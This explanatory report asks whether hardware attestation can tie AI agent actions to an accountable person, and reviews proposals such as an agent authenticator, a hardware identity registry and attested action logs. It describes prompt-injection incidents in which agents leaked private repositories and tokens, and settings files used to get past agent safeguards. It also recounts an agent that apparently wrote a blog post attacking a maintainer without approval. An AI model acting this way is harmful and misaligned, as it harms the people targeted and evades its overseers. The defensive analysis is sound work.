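# Can hardware attestation make a specific person accountable for what an AI agent does?

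## What hardware attestation is and what accountability would require

Hardware attestation lets someone check a computer's state remotely. A chip in the computer signs a statement about the computer's hardware and the software it has loaded. The recipient checks the signature and compares the statement with what it expected. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, defines attestation as a process that should establish that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications.

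A company can use attestation to keep tampered laptops off its network, and a hospital system can use it to avoid sending health records to a server in an unknown state. Some engineers and standards authors now want to extend it to AI agents, which push code, publish software packages and operate cloud resources for their users. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes using hardware keys and attestation to tie these actions to a named human. Whether that can work depends partly on what the hardware's signature covers and partly on what it takes to hold a person accountable.

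### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and if the function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who knows the hash of a program's approved version can therefore recognise any copy of it. The hash doesn't show whether the program is safe. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit of the code.

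A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message was signed with the private key and has not been altered since. The check does not show who controlled the private key when the message was signed.

A certificate fills part of that gap. It is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The reader has to trust the issuer, or trust someone who vouches for the issuer, and so on back to a "root" that the reader accepted in advance.

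### The TPM and the enclave

One of the two kinds of hardware that matter most here is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and records what software a computer loaded. TPMs are common, and Windows 11 requires one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims*.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor's memory that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, calls for a level of assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use inside the enclave, or change the code that works on it. "Outsiders" can include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the machine.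 The processor provides this protection largely by encrypting the enclave's memory with keys that no other software can obtain, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Intel's older SGX technology protects part of a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual computer, called a "confidential virtual machine", which can run ordinary applications without source code changes. Manufacturers now offer these features only on server chips, so an agent in a data centre may run inside an enclave, while an agent on a developer's laptop will more likely run alongside a TPM.

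That difference affects how much the hardware can attest to. A TPM protects its own keys, but it does not run the agent's program, and the Consortium points out that it cannot by itself guarantee that the data it receives is correct. It also does not inspect the computer. Another component has to send it the values it records, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre, the NCSC, accepts that a TPM can show that a system booted into a defined state, but only until the system loads unknown software, which the centre considers inevitable. With an enclave, the program runs inside the protected area and the hardware hashes its starting contents directly.

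### From measurement to quote

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software or configuration, recorded when it loads. On a computer with a TPM, the measurements form a chain. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that. The kernel can then hash an application. A modified bootloader cannot prevent its own hash from being recorded, because the read-only code takes the hash before the bootloader runs. The TPM keeps these values in registers that ordinary software can add to but cannot overwrite.

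For a confidential virtual machine, the chain instead begins with the host computer, which may be hostile. The host copies the starting image into memory and hands it over to the protected hardware, which then hashes it.

In both cases the measurement describes the software as it was when it loaded. The measurement stays the same if the program later misbehaves because of a bug, or because a language model inside it processed a web page with malicious instructions.

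A quote is the report of these measurements, signed by the hardware with a private attestation key. A quote from an enclave typically also includes details such as the processor model and firmware version. The signature alone would leave two weaknesses.

The first is the age of the quote, since someone could save a good quote, change the software and present the old quote afterwards. To prevent this, the checking party sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once, and the hardware includes the nonce in the data it signs. A quote that contains the nonce cannot be older than the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues note that the measurements in the quote can still be older, which matters for long-running agents. A server that started three weeks ago can sign three-week-old measurements with a nonce from this morning.

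The other weakness is that anybody can generate a key pair and sign an invented report. The hardware maker therefore endorses the attestation key, usually with a certificate stating that the private key exists only inside a genuine device. TPMs add an intermediate step. As Microsoft's *Glossary* describes, each TPM has an endorsement key that identifies it, and a separate attestation key can substitute for that identity, with a certificate linking the attestation key to a valid TPM.

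Privacy is a motive for such arrangements. A chip that always signs with the same key can be recognised wherever it is used. The Confidential Computing Consortium describes direct anonymous attestation schemes, which let a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. This makes accountability harder, because cryptographers designed the schemes so that a quote would not identify the device, let alone its owner.

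### The roles, and one exchange

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The architecture gives names to the parties in an attestation. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a confidential virtual machine, and the agent asks a public software registry to publish a new version of a package. The registry accepts packages only from machines in an approved state.

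| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence, here a quote | The company's virtual machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and keys | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect from approved software | The publisher of the agent's software |
| Verifier | Appraises the quote and issues a result | A checking service that the registry trusts |
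| Relying party | Acts on the result | The registry |

The exchange could run as follows.

1. The registry obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the company's machine.
2. The machine gives the nonce to its protected hardware and requests a quote.
3. The hardware gathers the measurements and signs them together with the nonce.
4. The machine returns the quote to the registry, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
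5. The verifier follows the certificates back to the chip maker's root, checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The verifier returns its result, and the registry applies its own policy and accepts or refuses the package.

RFC 9334 calls this the background-check model, after an employer who contacts an applicant's former school. In the alternative passport model, the machine gets a result from the verifier beforehand and can show it to any number of relying parties. That saves work, but the result ages, so each relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

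Much of the value of hardware attestation comes from separating roles. When an agent's software reports on itself, the same software acts, records what it did and vouches for the record. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, argues that the IETF's scheme separates these roles because one party supplies the measurements and another judges them. RFC 9334, which defines the architecture, allows this separation but does not require it. One organisation can fill several roles, so a company could verify its own machines and ask outsiders to trust the result.

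A successful exchange gives the registry good evidence that a genuine chip signed recently, for a machine that loaded approved software. It doesn't show who is behind the request. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network. Every healthy laptop of the same make would pass a check based on the manufacturer's endorsement, so the company needs further information, such as a public key for the particular device or its user. Someone also has to keep a record, separate from the attestation, of whose key that is.

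### What an AI agent is

In this report, an AI agent is a model together with the program that runs it (the runtime), its tools and its credentials. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text, including requests for action. The runtime passes those requests to tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment service. The credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that give the agent access to other services.

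Papers use the word "agent" differently. Ganesan uses it only for the model-driven process and whatever that process starts, treats all of that as untrusted, and counts the runtime as a separate and more reliable part. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, separates the trained model, the configured agent, the running copy (the "workload") and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Under this division, "which agent did this?" can have several correct answers, because many differently configured agents can use the same model, and thousands of copies of one configuration can run at once.

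An agent's operator and its principal can be different parties. The operator runs the agent and controls its machine or account. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A developer who runs an agent on a personal laptop is both. If a company hosts a shopping agent for its customers, the company is the operator and each customer is a principal. Either may blame the other for an unwanted purchase.

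### Four requirements of accountability

If the registry's new package deleted its users' files, those users would need four things to hold someone accountable.

The user first has to find a person, meaning an identifiable human being or organisation with a name and an address where a court could send papers. A public key or an account name can at best help the user find that person.

The user must also attribute the action to that person, by showing that the person's own agent published the package, not another agent or a thief with a copied token. Current practice makes this hard. Ganesan lists "missing attribution" among the recurring failures in recent incidents, where services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's and nothing binds an action to whoever authorised it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys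 and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. If six colleagues and their agents share one key, the registry's log shows only which key was used, so any of the six could be responsible.

Accountability would also require evidence of what the person authorised. The developer may have told the agent to fix a bug and never considered publication. The best evidence would be a mandate, a statement signed by the person that sets out what the agent may do, where, and until when. Agents also pass tasks to other agents, so the evidence may have to cover a delegation chain, in which the person authorises one agent and that agent authorises the next. A reviewer could compare what was permitted with an action record, a signed log entry of what the agent did and under whose authority. If the operator's own software wrote that record, any doubts about the operator's reliability also apply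 to the record.

Finally, a legal rule must make the person liable, and a court or regulator must be able to enforce it against them. The agent cannot be liable in their place because it has no legal personhood. Otsuka and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, which leaves open how far general rules of contract and negligence already suffice.

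Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the others. If a person signs a mandate under a false name, the mandate shows what somebody authorised but not whom to sue. Conversely, a company may be liable for an act that none of its staff approved.

### The runtime, the model and the person

People may look to a quote for proof of three separate things: which runtime was in place, which model it used, and who controlled the agent.

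The runtime is the most natural fit for attestation because it is software that a machine loads. Measurement can cover it, provided the chain of measurements continues past the operating system to the runtime.

The model is harder to attest. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, are a data file, and a quote covers them only if the operator arranges for the machine to measure that file too. Sokolov describes this as an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today. And many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, which a quote from the agent's machine does not describe.

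Measurements describe software and configuration, not the person controlling the agent. A quote may identify a chip, and a sales record or a company's inventory may connect that chip to an owner. A fingerprint or PIN check on a personal device may add evidence that a particular user approved something. These links to a person depend on records and procedures outside the quote, and each can fail while the quote remains valid. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of machine identities, argues that verified hardware is insufficient even for governing the agent, and calls for attestation of the agent's capabilities as well.

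### Three views

Ganesan proposes tying every agent to a person through hardware. A separate program, the authenticator, would keep all the agent's keys in secure hardware and sign on the agent's behalf. It would sign only under a mandate signed by a named human, who would also approve each high-risk action separately. The service on the other end would use attestation to check how well the keys are protected.

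Sokolov takes a more limited view, in which attestation is one of several layers of evidence. An attestation quote is evidence about the state of the platform, and a separate action record about what someone authorised and what the agent did. A reviewer needs both, bound together so that nobody can swap either afterwards.

On the remaining view, an agent is something people and companies use, and existing law already makes a user, operator or supplier answer for the harm it does. Contracts, account details and payment records usually identify that party, so people in a dispute seldom need a chip's signature to establish who is responsible.

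## The case for tying every agent to a person through hardware

People who want to tie agents to humans through hardware start from how agents log in today. A coding agent usually uses whatever credentials it finds in its developer's environment, such as a key for a code host or a token for a package registry. These are bearer secrets, meaning anyone with a copy can use them from any machine for everything they permit. Ganesan argues that agents make this old weakness worse because they read text written by strangers and may follow instructions hidden in it (an attack called prompt injection). They also start other programs that their safeguards don't monitor, and they act without a person checking each step.

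### Stolen tokens and an unnamed operator

Ganesan collects five incidents from 2025 and 2026. In one, an attacker posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. An agent read the issue, opened its user's private repositories and published their contents. It could do this because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. In another, a crafted title on a proposed code change hijacked several coding agents running in automated build systems, and the agents leaked the secrets stored there. Other attackers used branch names to steal tokens and settings files to get past safeguards that ran inside the agent.

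In the two remaining incidents, malware spread through software packages. Malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running the AI tools installed there to search for secrets. The Shai-Hulud worm stole tokens for GitHub and npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, and then published itself in packages its victims maintained.

Surveys that Ganesan cites suggest such credentials are common. Astrix Security analysed 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, a protocol that can grant limited and expiring access. GitGuardian, which scans for leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones on public GitHub in 2025. MCP configuration files held 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 were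 valid.

These incidents are good evidence of the need for better credentials, but weaker evidence of the need for accountability. Ganesan traces them to secrets that were too broad, too easy to read or too long-lived, and to safeguards that an attacker could switch off. Ganesan does not list missing attribution as a cause of any of the five. It becomes a problem afterwards, when someone has to work out who used a copied token.

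A case from February 2026 concerns attribution more directly. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026), a software developer, concluded that the account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers without registering. The agent responded to the closure with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that whoever deployed the agent was responsible in theory, but that finding out whose computer it ran on was impossible in practice.

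The operator later came forward, but anonymously. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. Shambaugh could not verify any of this. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an agent. He had found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. So the public still had neither a name nor reliable evidence of what the operator had authorised.

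Existing systems authenticate software, devices and network endpoints, but none keeps a durable link to the human who authorised an agent. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, calls this a lack of "human anchoring". Beyer adds that people can copy an agent across platforms, and nobody can then tell which copies are authorised. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it defines the problem without proposing a protocol.

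### A passkey for agents

Ganesan's solution borrows from the passkey, which many people already use instead of a password. A passkey is a key pair that belongs to one website. Secure hardware often stores the private key, and the browser determines which site a signature is for, so a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one. An agent cannot use a passkey on its own because every login requires a person to do something physical, such as touch a fingerprint reader.

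The Agent Authenticator would give agents keys with similar properties and require the human gesture only for decisions that need it. The model outputs a request for an action but never handles a key. The runtime reads the service's address from the live encrypted connection, and the authenticator, which runs with separate privileges, signs for that address. An attacker who gets the model to contact a fake package registry doesn't get a usable login, because the authenticator has no key for the fake address.

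The design uses four keys.

| Key | Holder | Use | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The human's passkey device | Signs mandates and approvals | Long |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | Life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The same hardware, with one key for each pairing of agent and service | Logs the agent in | On a local machine, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key; in the cloud, one task |
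| Evidence key | The same hardware, apart from the credential keys | Signs action records | Replaced at intervals |

Services would also learn how well the hardware protects these keys. Chip makers use different attestation formats, so the authenticator would translate them into four assurance levels:

- **AL0:** software holds the keys.
- **AL1:** the operating system's key store holds them without hardware isolation, or the agent has only an identity issued by its cloud provider.
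- **AL2:** dedicated secure hardware such as a TPM holds them, but the other software on the machine is not isolated.
- **AL3:** an enclave holds them, isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime.

A package registry could then adopt a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without studying each vendor's format. Ganesan expects a developer's laptop to reach AL2 and a confidential virtual machine to reach AL3. Only AL3 includes a measurement of the runtime, which supplies the address that the authenticator signs for, so at AL2 the service has good evidence about the key but much less about the software that uses it.

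### From mandate to action record

Suppose a developer wants an agent to maintain one package. The runtime asks the package registry to register the agent, and the registry returns a nonce. The authenticator creates a key pair for that registry alone and produces an attestation that includes the nonce. It then shows the developer a draft mandate in plain language, on the laptop or on a phone.

The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the expiry date, the agent's key, the authenticator and the lowest acceptable assurance level. It also specifies which actions need fresh approval and whether the agent may delegate. The developer signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey. A passkey normally signs a challenge from a website. Ganesan replaces that challenge with a hash of the mandate, so existing passkey devices would need no changes. The registry checks the attestation, the signature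 and the mandate, then stores the agent's public key under the developer's account. It can later revoke that key without affecting the developer's own login.

When the agent wants to publish a new version, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. Publication needs fresh approval, so the authenticator sends a summary of that action to the developer's device. The developer's signature covers a hash of the exact request, including the registry's challenge and a counter, so nobody can reuse the signature for another release. This step works the same way whether the agent runs on the developer's laptop or in a distant data centre.

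The package registry then makes these checks, in this order:

1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service name and address in the request match the registry's own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has gone up. If it hasn't, someone may have cloned the key, and the registry revokes the credential.
6. The hash of the mandate matches the registered one, which has not expired.
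7. The mandate permits this action.
8. The assurance level satisfies both the mandate and the registry's policy.
9. A valid human approval of this exact request is attached, if the action needs one.

If every check succeeds, the registry issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. A thief who copied the token would also need to use that key, which does not leave the hardware.

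The authenticator writes an action record whenever it signs or refuses a request. It signs each record with the evidence key, so an agent compromised by a prompt injection cannot forge one. Each record also includes a hash of the one before, so a later deletion breaks the chain. The authenticator sends the latest hash to every service it deals with and periodically registers it with an outside log. An administrator could still switch the authenticator off, but this would leave a gap that others could prove.

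This would be a large improvement on a shared token for the users whose files the package deleted. They could ask the registry for a signed mandate, a signed approval of that release and the account both belong to. The developer could no longer say that a thief had copied a token to another machine. But the record covers only actions that need a credential. If the agent edits local files, the runtime itself reports the edit, and the authenticator labels the entry as self-reported.

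Ganesan has not built or tested the Agent Authenticator. The security analysis is informal, and the predicted results for the five incidents (three blocked, two contained) are judgments based on incident reports. Ganesan plans a reference implementation for Linux, macOS and one confidential-computing environment, followed by formal proofs of the main security properties.

The design may be easier to adopt than a new identity system because it attaches to protocols that services already use, including OAuth and the usual code-host logins. For a service that supports none of these, the authenticator could obtain a conventional token, keep it away from the model, and record the action at AL1 or lower. Ganesan argues that the alternatives each leave part of the problem unsolved. For example, OAuth normally issues bearer tokens, and identity systems for cloud workloads make no provision for a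 human approver.

### One chip, one identity

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) starts with the chip, whereas Ganesan starts with a person's account and adds an agent to it. Drake's proposal is also an Internet-Draft submitted by an individual, and the current version dates from October 2026. It would give every agent a permanent identifier in a single worldwide registry modelled on the domain name system. A governance authority would set policy, one operator would keep the database, and competing registrars would enrol agents.

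To enrol an agent on a computer with a TPM, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's endorsement key. It then has the TPM prove that it holds both this key and the agent's signing key. Finally, it submits a hash of the endorsement key to the registry, and enrolment fails if that hash already belongs to another identity. A smart card or USB security token can replace the TPM, with its serial number as the unique value. The reservation is permanent, so someone who buys a used computer cannot enrol its TPM for a new agent if the previous owner already enrolled it.

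In *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification*, Drake (2026) proposes using hardware to limit Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many. Software identities cost almost nothing to create, and AI can now solve the puzzles and write the varied messages that used to slow spammers down. But if each identity needs its own chip, somebody has to buy ten thousand chips to run ten thousand fake agents, however capable the AI behind them. Drake calls this a "cost floor" and applies it to email. Automated senders would add a hardware-backed signature to each message, and receiving servers could build up a reputation for each sender. Drake excludes individual human users because the loss of privacy would be disproportionate for them.

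The cost argument applies to only two of the registry's five trust tiers, "sovereign" for physical TPMs and "portable" for cards and tokens. The "enclave" and "virtual" tiers may protect a key well, but the holder or the cloud provider can often create more keys at will. The "declared" tier accepts ordinary software keys. The argument also requires a single registry, since a chip could otherwise get a new identity from each competing registry.

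The scarcity of chips would hinder a spammer who needs thousands of fake senders more than a person running one agent. The operator in the matplotlib case needed only one identity, and anyone with a recent laptop probably already owns a suitable chip. If the operator's account is true, the agent ran on a virtual machine, whose virtual TPM would not qualify for the sovereign tier.

The registry also does not identify a person by itself. Drake writes that human operators are "accommodated but not required", and the registry's record must not include their contact details, though a registrar may collect them separately. The injured users in the package example would therefore find a permanent identifier and perhaps a registrar, and would depend on whatever details that registrar had chosen or been required to collect. The registry does allow an agent to build a lasting reputation, because an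 agent that misbehaves cannot return under a new name on the same chip.

Drake has also narrowed the claims for the hardware. The March 2026 version of the email proposal said it would prove that a message "was composed on a device" containing a genuine security component. The April version claims only that the sending system has access to such a component. The registry draft acknowledges that malware on the agent's computer may be able to use the protected key and act as the agent, and that a dishonest registrar could pass off software keys as hardware keys without the central database being able to detect it.

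Unlike the Agent Authenticator, the registry has working code. Drake runs a beta registrar that has enrolled agents at all five tiers. Drake also runs an email service and a chat platform that accept the identities. The draft lists no implementation by anyone else. The current procedure for enrolling a TPM exists only as a proof of concept, which Drake tried on four chips.

### The Human Root of Trust

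*The Human Root of Trust* (2026), a framework published anonymously in the public domain in February, makes the broadest version of the case. Its central demand is that "every agent must trace to a human", and it presents this as a moral claim, not a technical requirement. It argues that commerce and law depend on trust, that trust depends on accountability, and that accountability rarely works when engineers add it to a finished system. Because agents are only now beginning to make payments and sign contracts, the framework calls for building the link to a human before their infrastructure is established.

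The framework distinguishes three cases. In the first, no human is accountable for the agent. In the second, the human is represented only by a password or key that others can steal. In the third, the human is known, but the agent's actions leave no trail. The matplotlib agent resembles the first case, and most of Ganesan's incidents involve the second. A remedy would have to combine biometric proof that the person behind the agent is a real and unique human, hardware keys that tie that person to a device, and a layer that checks every action beforehand and signs a receipt afterwards.

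This requirement is stricter than Ganesan's, since the human at the root cannot be a company and every action needs a receipt. But the framework is looser about hardware than its language suggests, because it allows an "open path" on which software manages the device keys. It claims that both this path and the hardware path produce the same kind of receipt, fit for audits and legal proceedings, but it describes no protocol, experiment or legal analysis to support this claim.

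The biometric proof may also show that a unique person exists without revealing who it is. That would prevent one person from posing as a thousand principals, but someone with a legal claim needs that person's name. The framework does not explain who would hold the name or when they would have to disclose it.

### What the case assumes

Tying every agent to a person would require services to turn away agents that aren't tied to one. A service cannot do this reliably if an agent can log in like a human. The matplotlib agent used its own GitHub account, and a rule for registered agents would not have affected it unless GitHub had recognised it as an agent or demanded the same proof from all users. Ganesan accepts that adoption depends on services and identity providers, and offers the link to existing protocols as a way to make adoption easier.

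The proposals also rely on someone to connect a key to a name. A passkey proves control of a key but contains no verified name, so Ganesan's "named human" has to be identified some other way. In a company, the employer's identity provider can supply the verified name. On a public website, the name may be whatever the user typed when opening the account, and none of the package registry's nine checks would detect a false name.

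Supporters of tying agents to people through hardware disagree about privacy. Beyer warns against global identifiers and any mechanism that lets others track people across contexts. Drake's permanent identifier is designed to make activity easy to link, and Drake acknowledges that it can indirectly expose information about a human operator or customer. Ganesan would send services only the assurance level where possible, which reduces linking but doesn't eliminate it.

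Every version of the case depends on trusting the hardware makers and the certificates they issue. Ganesan's threat model excludes physical attacks on secure hardware, although researchers have extracted keys that way, and compromised identity providers, which could vouch for the wrong person. The approvals also mean little if people stop reading the requests, and Ganesan wants user studies of that risk.

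Ganesan also excludes a human approver who knowingly approves harm. The authenticator would not stop such a person, but it would keep a signed approval of the harmful act, so this exclusion weakens accountability only a little.

Excluding adversaries with administrator rights on the developer's machine is a much more serious limitation. The exclusion is reasonable for protecting developers from thieves and hijacked agents, which is mainly what Ganesan designed the authenticator to do. In a dispute, however, the adversary may be the developer, who usually has administrator rights on their own laptop. Most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program asked the hardware for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check of which programs it launched. Ganesan concedes that an administrator can defeat this check. A dishonest developer could therefore sign something else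 with the agent's key and blame the agent. If an intruder took over an honest developer's laptop, the developer might be unable to prove it.

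## The case for attestation as one layer of evidence

A developer who can make the agent's key sign anything can usually also put anything in the agent's log. Sokolov's more limited case for attestation addresses this problem by keeping the log as the main record and using hardware to provide evidence about the software that wrote it.

### Logs as self-reports

Sokolov calls the log an "action evidence package". Each entry records an identifier for the action, who or what authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The agent's software signs the entries and chains them together.

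The weakness is that the same software supplies every field in the log, so, as Sokolov puts it, "the witness is also the suspect". A company can tell a regulator that its agent runs a particular audited model, then substitute another model or modify the host computer to disable a safety filter. The log can still be complete and correctly signed. The signature shows that someone used the runtime's key, but not what the runtime was.

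The records from Ganesan's authenticator have the same weakness if the suspect is an operator with administrator rights, though the developer's signed mandate is better evidence. Sokolov's log format does not require evidence that strong. The authoriser in an entry can be a human approver, a delegated credential or an automated policy check, so an action can count as authorised without being tied to a named person.

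Sokolov compares the log to the logbook an aircraft's crew keeps, and attestation to the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison works for custody, since the operator builds neither the recorder nor the chip. But it makes attestation seem more informative than it is, because a flight recorder stores what the aircraft did throughout the flight, while an attestation quote contains no history of the agent's actions.

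### Binding the record to the quote

Presenting a log entry and a quote side by side would prove little, because an operator could pair a genuine quote with an altered entry. Sokolov joins them through the quote's "qualifying data", a field that the requester fills in and the TPM signs. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent acts, and its runtime writes an entry that includes the outcome.
2. An outside appraiser sends a fresh nonce.
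3. The machine hashes the outcome, combines the hash with the nonce, and passes the result to the TPM as qualifying data.
4. The TPM signs the qualifying data together with its register values, which hold the measurements.
5. The appraiser repeats the calculation using the entry it received and the nonce it issued. It then checks the signature and compares the registers with the reference values.

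In a quote, the TPM signs the register values together with a value that combines the nonce and a hash of the outcome. If someone later changes the outcome, its hash changes and the signed value no longer matches. An old quote fails because it contains the wrong nonce, and a machine with different measured software produces different register values.

Engineers have used this technique for years. Intel's SGX has a field for such data in its reports, and a system called Keylime continuously compares TPM quotes with reference values. Sokolov claims novelty only for linking the technique to records of an agent's actions.

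A nonce for each action requires an appraiser to be online whenever the agent acts. RFC 9334 also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, or "epoch identifiers", which a trusted party sends out at intervals. Either would work better for an agent that acts often, but would tie the quote less precisely to the time of the action.

The binding also offers less protection when the operator is the suspect, because a TPM signs the qualifying data it receives whether or not that data is true. The binding prevents anyone from replacing the outcome after the TPM has signed, but a dishonest program could submit a false outcome beforehand and get a valid quote for it. To rule this out, the measurements would have to cover the program that wrote the entry, and unmeasured programs would have to be prevented from requesting quotes with the same key. An enclave that contains the agent's whole runtime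 comes closer to this than a TPM in a laptop, where an administrator can start other software after boot.

### An experiment on an emulated TPM

Sokolov tried the protocol on a single workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated boot put measurements into four registers. The last held a stand-in for the model's measurement, a labelled hash that did not come from any real model file. Sokolov made up the action record and wrote a minimal checker in place of a full verifier.

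| Test | What Sokolov presented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | A quote from the approved state, with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | A quote with a different value in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid, but the registers don't match the reference values |
| C | The quote from test A, in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | A forged outcome, with the quote from test A | Rejected, because the outcome does not match the signed data |

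All four tests came out as Sokolov intended. They show that ordinary TPM tools can carry out the protocol from start to finish. They are not evidence that the protocol would withstand a dishonest operator, because whoever runs an emulator can read its keys. The checker also skipped the manufacturer's certificates, which would let a verifier distinguish a genuine TPM from an emulated one.

Sokolov acknowledges these limits and adds others. Test B changed a stand-in value, so the experiment did not measure an actual model. Test C covered a replayed quote but not a lapsed certificate or an expired token. The binding also doesn't show that a model would give the same output again, and a reviewer usually can't check an output by re-running the model, because word selection is partly random. Sokolov's next step would be a study with real hardware, a full verifier and a properly measured model.

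Even after a successful study, a reviewer would have to trust some parties. Sokolov writes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Instead of taking the operator's word, the reviewer has to rely on the hardware maker's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

### Authorised but contested

Most reviewers cannot interpret register values, so Sokolov reduces the evidence to two short verdicts. One is based on the action record and the applicable policy, and the other on the appraisal of the attestation quote.

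| Question | Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the action have permission? | Authorised | The record shows a valid authoriser at the time |
| | Unauthorised | The authorisation was missing, invalid or revoked |
| | Indeterminate | The record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell |
| Was the platform what the operator claimed? | Attested | The quote matches the reference values and endorsements |
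| | Contested | The verifier appraised the quote and found a mismatch |
| | Expired | The quote is stale, or a key, endorsement or reference value has lapsed |

The two verdicts can combine in nine ways. The experiment covered three of them, since its made-up record was always authorised.

The combination of "authorised" and "contested" is what justifies the extra hardware. Suppose a company has assured a package registry that a reviewed model prepares its releases, and someone at the company then swaps in a cheaper one. The developer approves a release, the agent publishes it, and users lose their files. The log shows a valid approval followed by the approved action, so a reviewer with only the log would find nothing wrong. The attestation quote shows that the platform differed from the one the company had described. Hardware adds less when the action is unauthorised, because an honest log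 already shows that.

A contested verdict gives the reviewer a reason to investigate and the company something specific to explain, but it does not prove dishonesty. A routine update to the firmware or the model changes its hash, so an untampered machine will fail the check until someone updates the reference values. The mismatch also does not show that the substituted model caused the damage.

The best combination of verdicts, "authorised" and "attested", is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent hijacked by a prompt injection could receive both if it stayed within its mandate.

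An operator who expects a mismatch might withhold the quote, and none of the three platform verdicts covers that case. "Expired" is for out-of-date evidence, and "indeterminate" applies only to authorisation. Anyone using the scheme would need a rule for missing quotes, such as refusing any high-risk action without one.

### Records from the user, the agent and the service

Another remedy for the self-report problem is to have other parties keep records too, which needs no special hardware. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) bases its design on this. Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, also co-wrote RFC 9334. The document is an Internet-Draft, and its current version dates from 7 September 2026.

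In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they can't cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to know which of the three agents went wrong. Each company's log would contain that company's own version of events.

Under the proposed architecture, each participant records its own part. The user's side keeps the prompts and approvals, and the agents record what they did and what they delegated. The services record the requests as they received them, regardless of what the agents reported. If the user's agent asked for the cheapest fare and the airline received an order for business class, the change must have occurred between those two records.

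Every request carries an "audit context" that lets an auditor link the records. It includes an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, the current actor and the party it acts for. One sample record in the draft shows "agent-42" creating a calendar event for "user-123" and refers back to the conversation that prompted it. In another, the same agent allows a sub-agent to send email until 10:30 that morning.

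Permissions can also change while an agent works. A procurement agent may run for weeks, gaining some permissions through approvals and losing others when they expire. The draft has a separate kind of record for these changes. An auditor can replay these records in sequence to find out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, but would still have to ask the account's issuer who "user-123" is.

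Hardware attestation is optional in this design. Kühlewind and Birkholz also use "attestation" more broadly than RFC 9334 does. They count an agent's signature on its own claims as weak attestation, and hardware evidence appraised by a separate verifier as strong attestation. If hardware evidence is unavailable, a record can include that fact, which would fill the gap in Sokolov's vocabulary.

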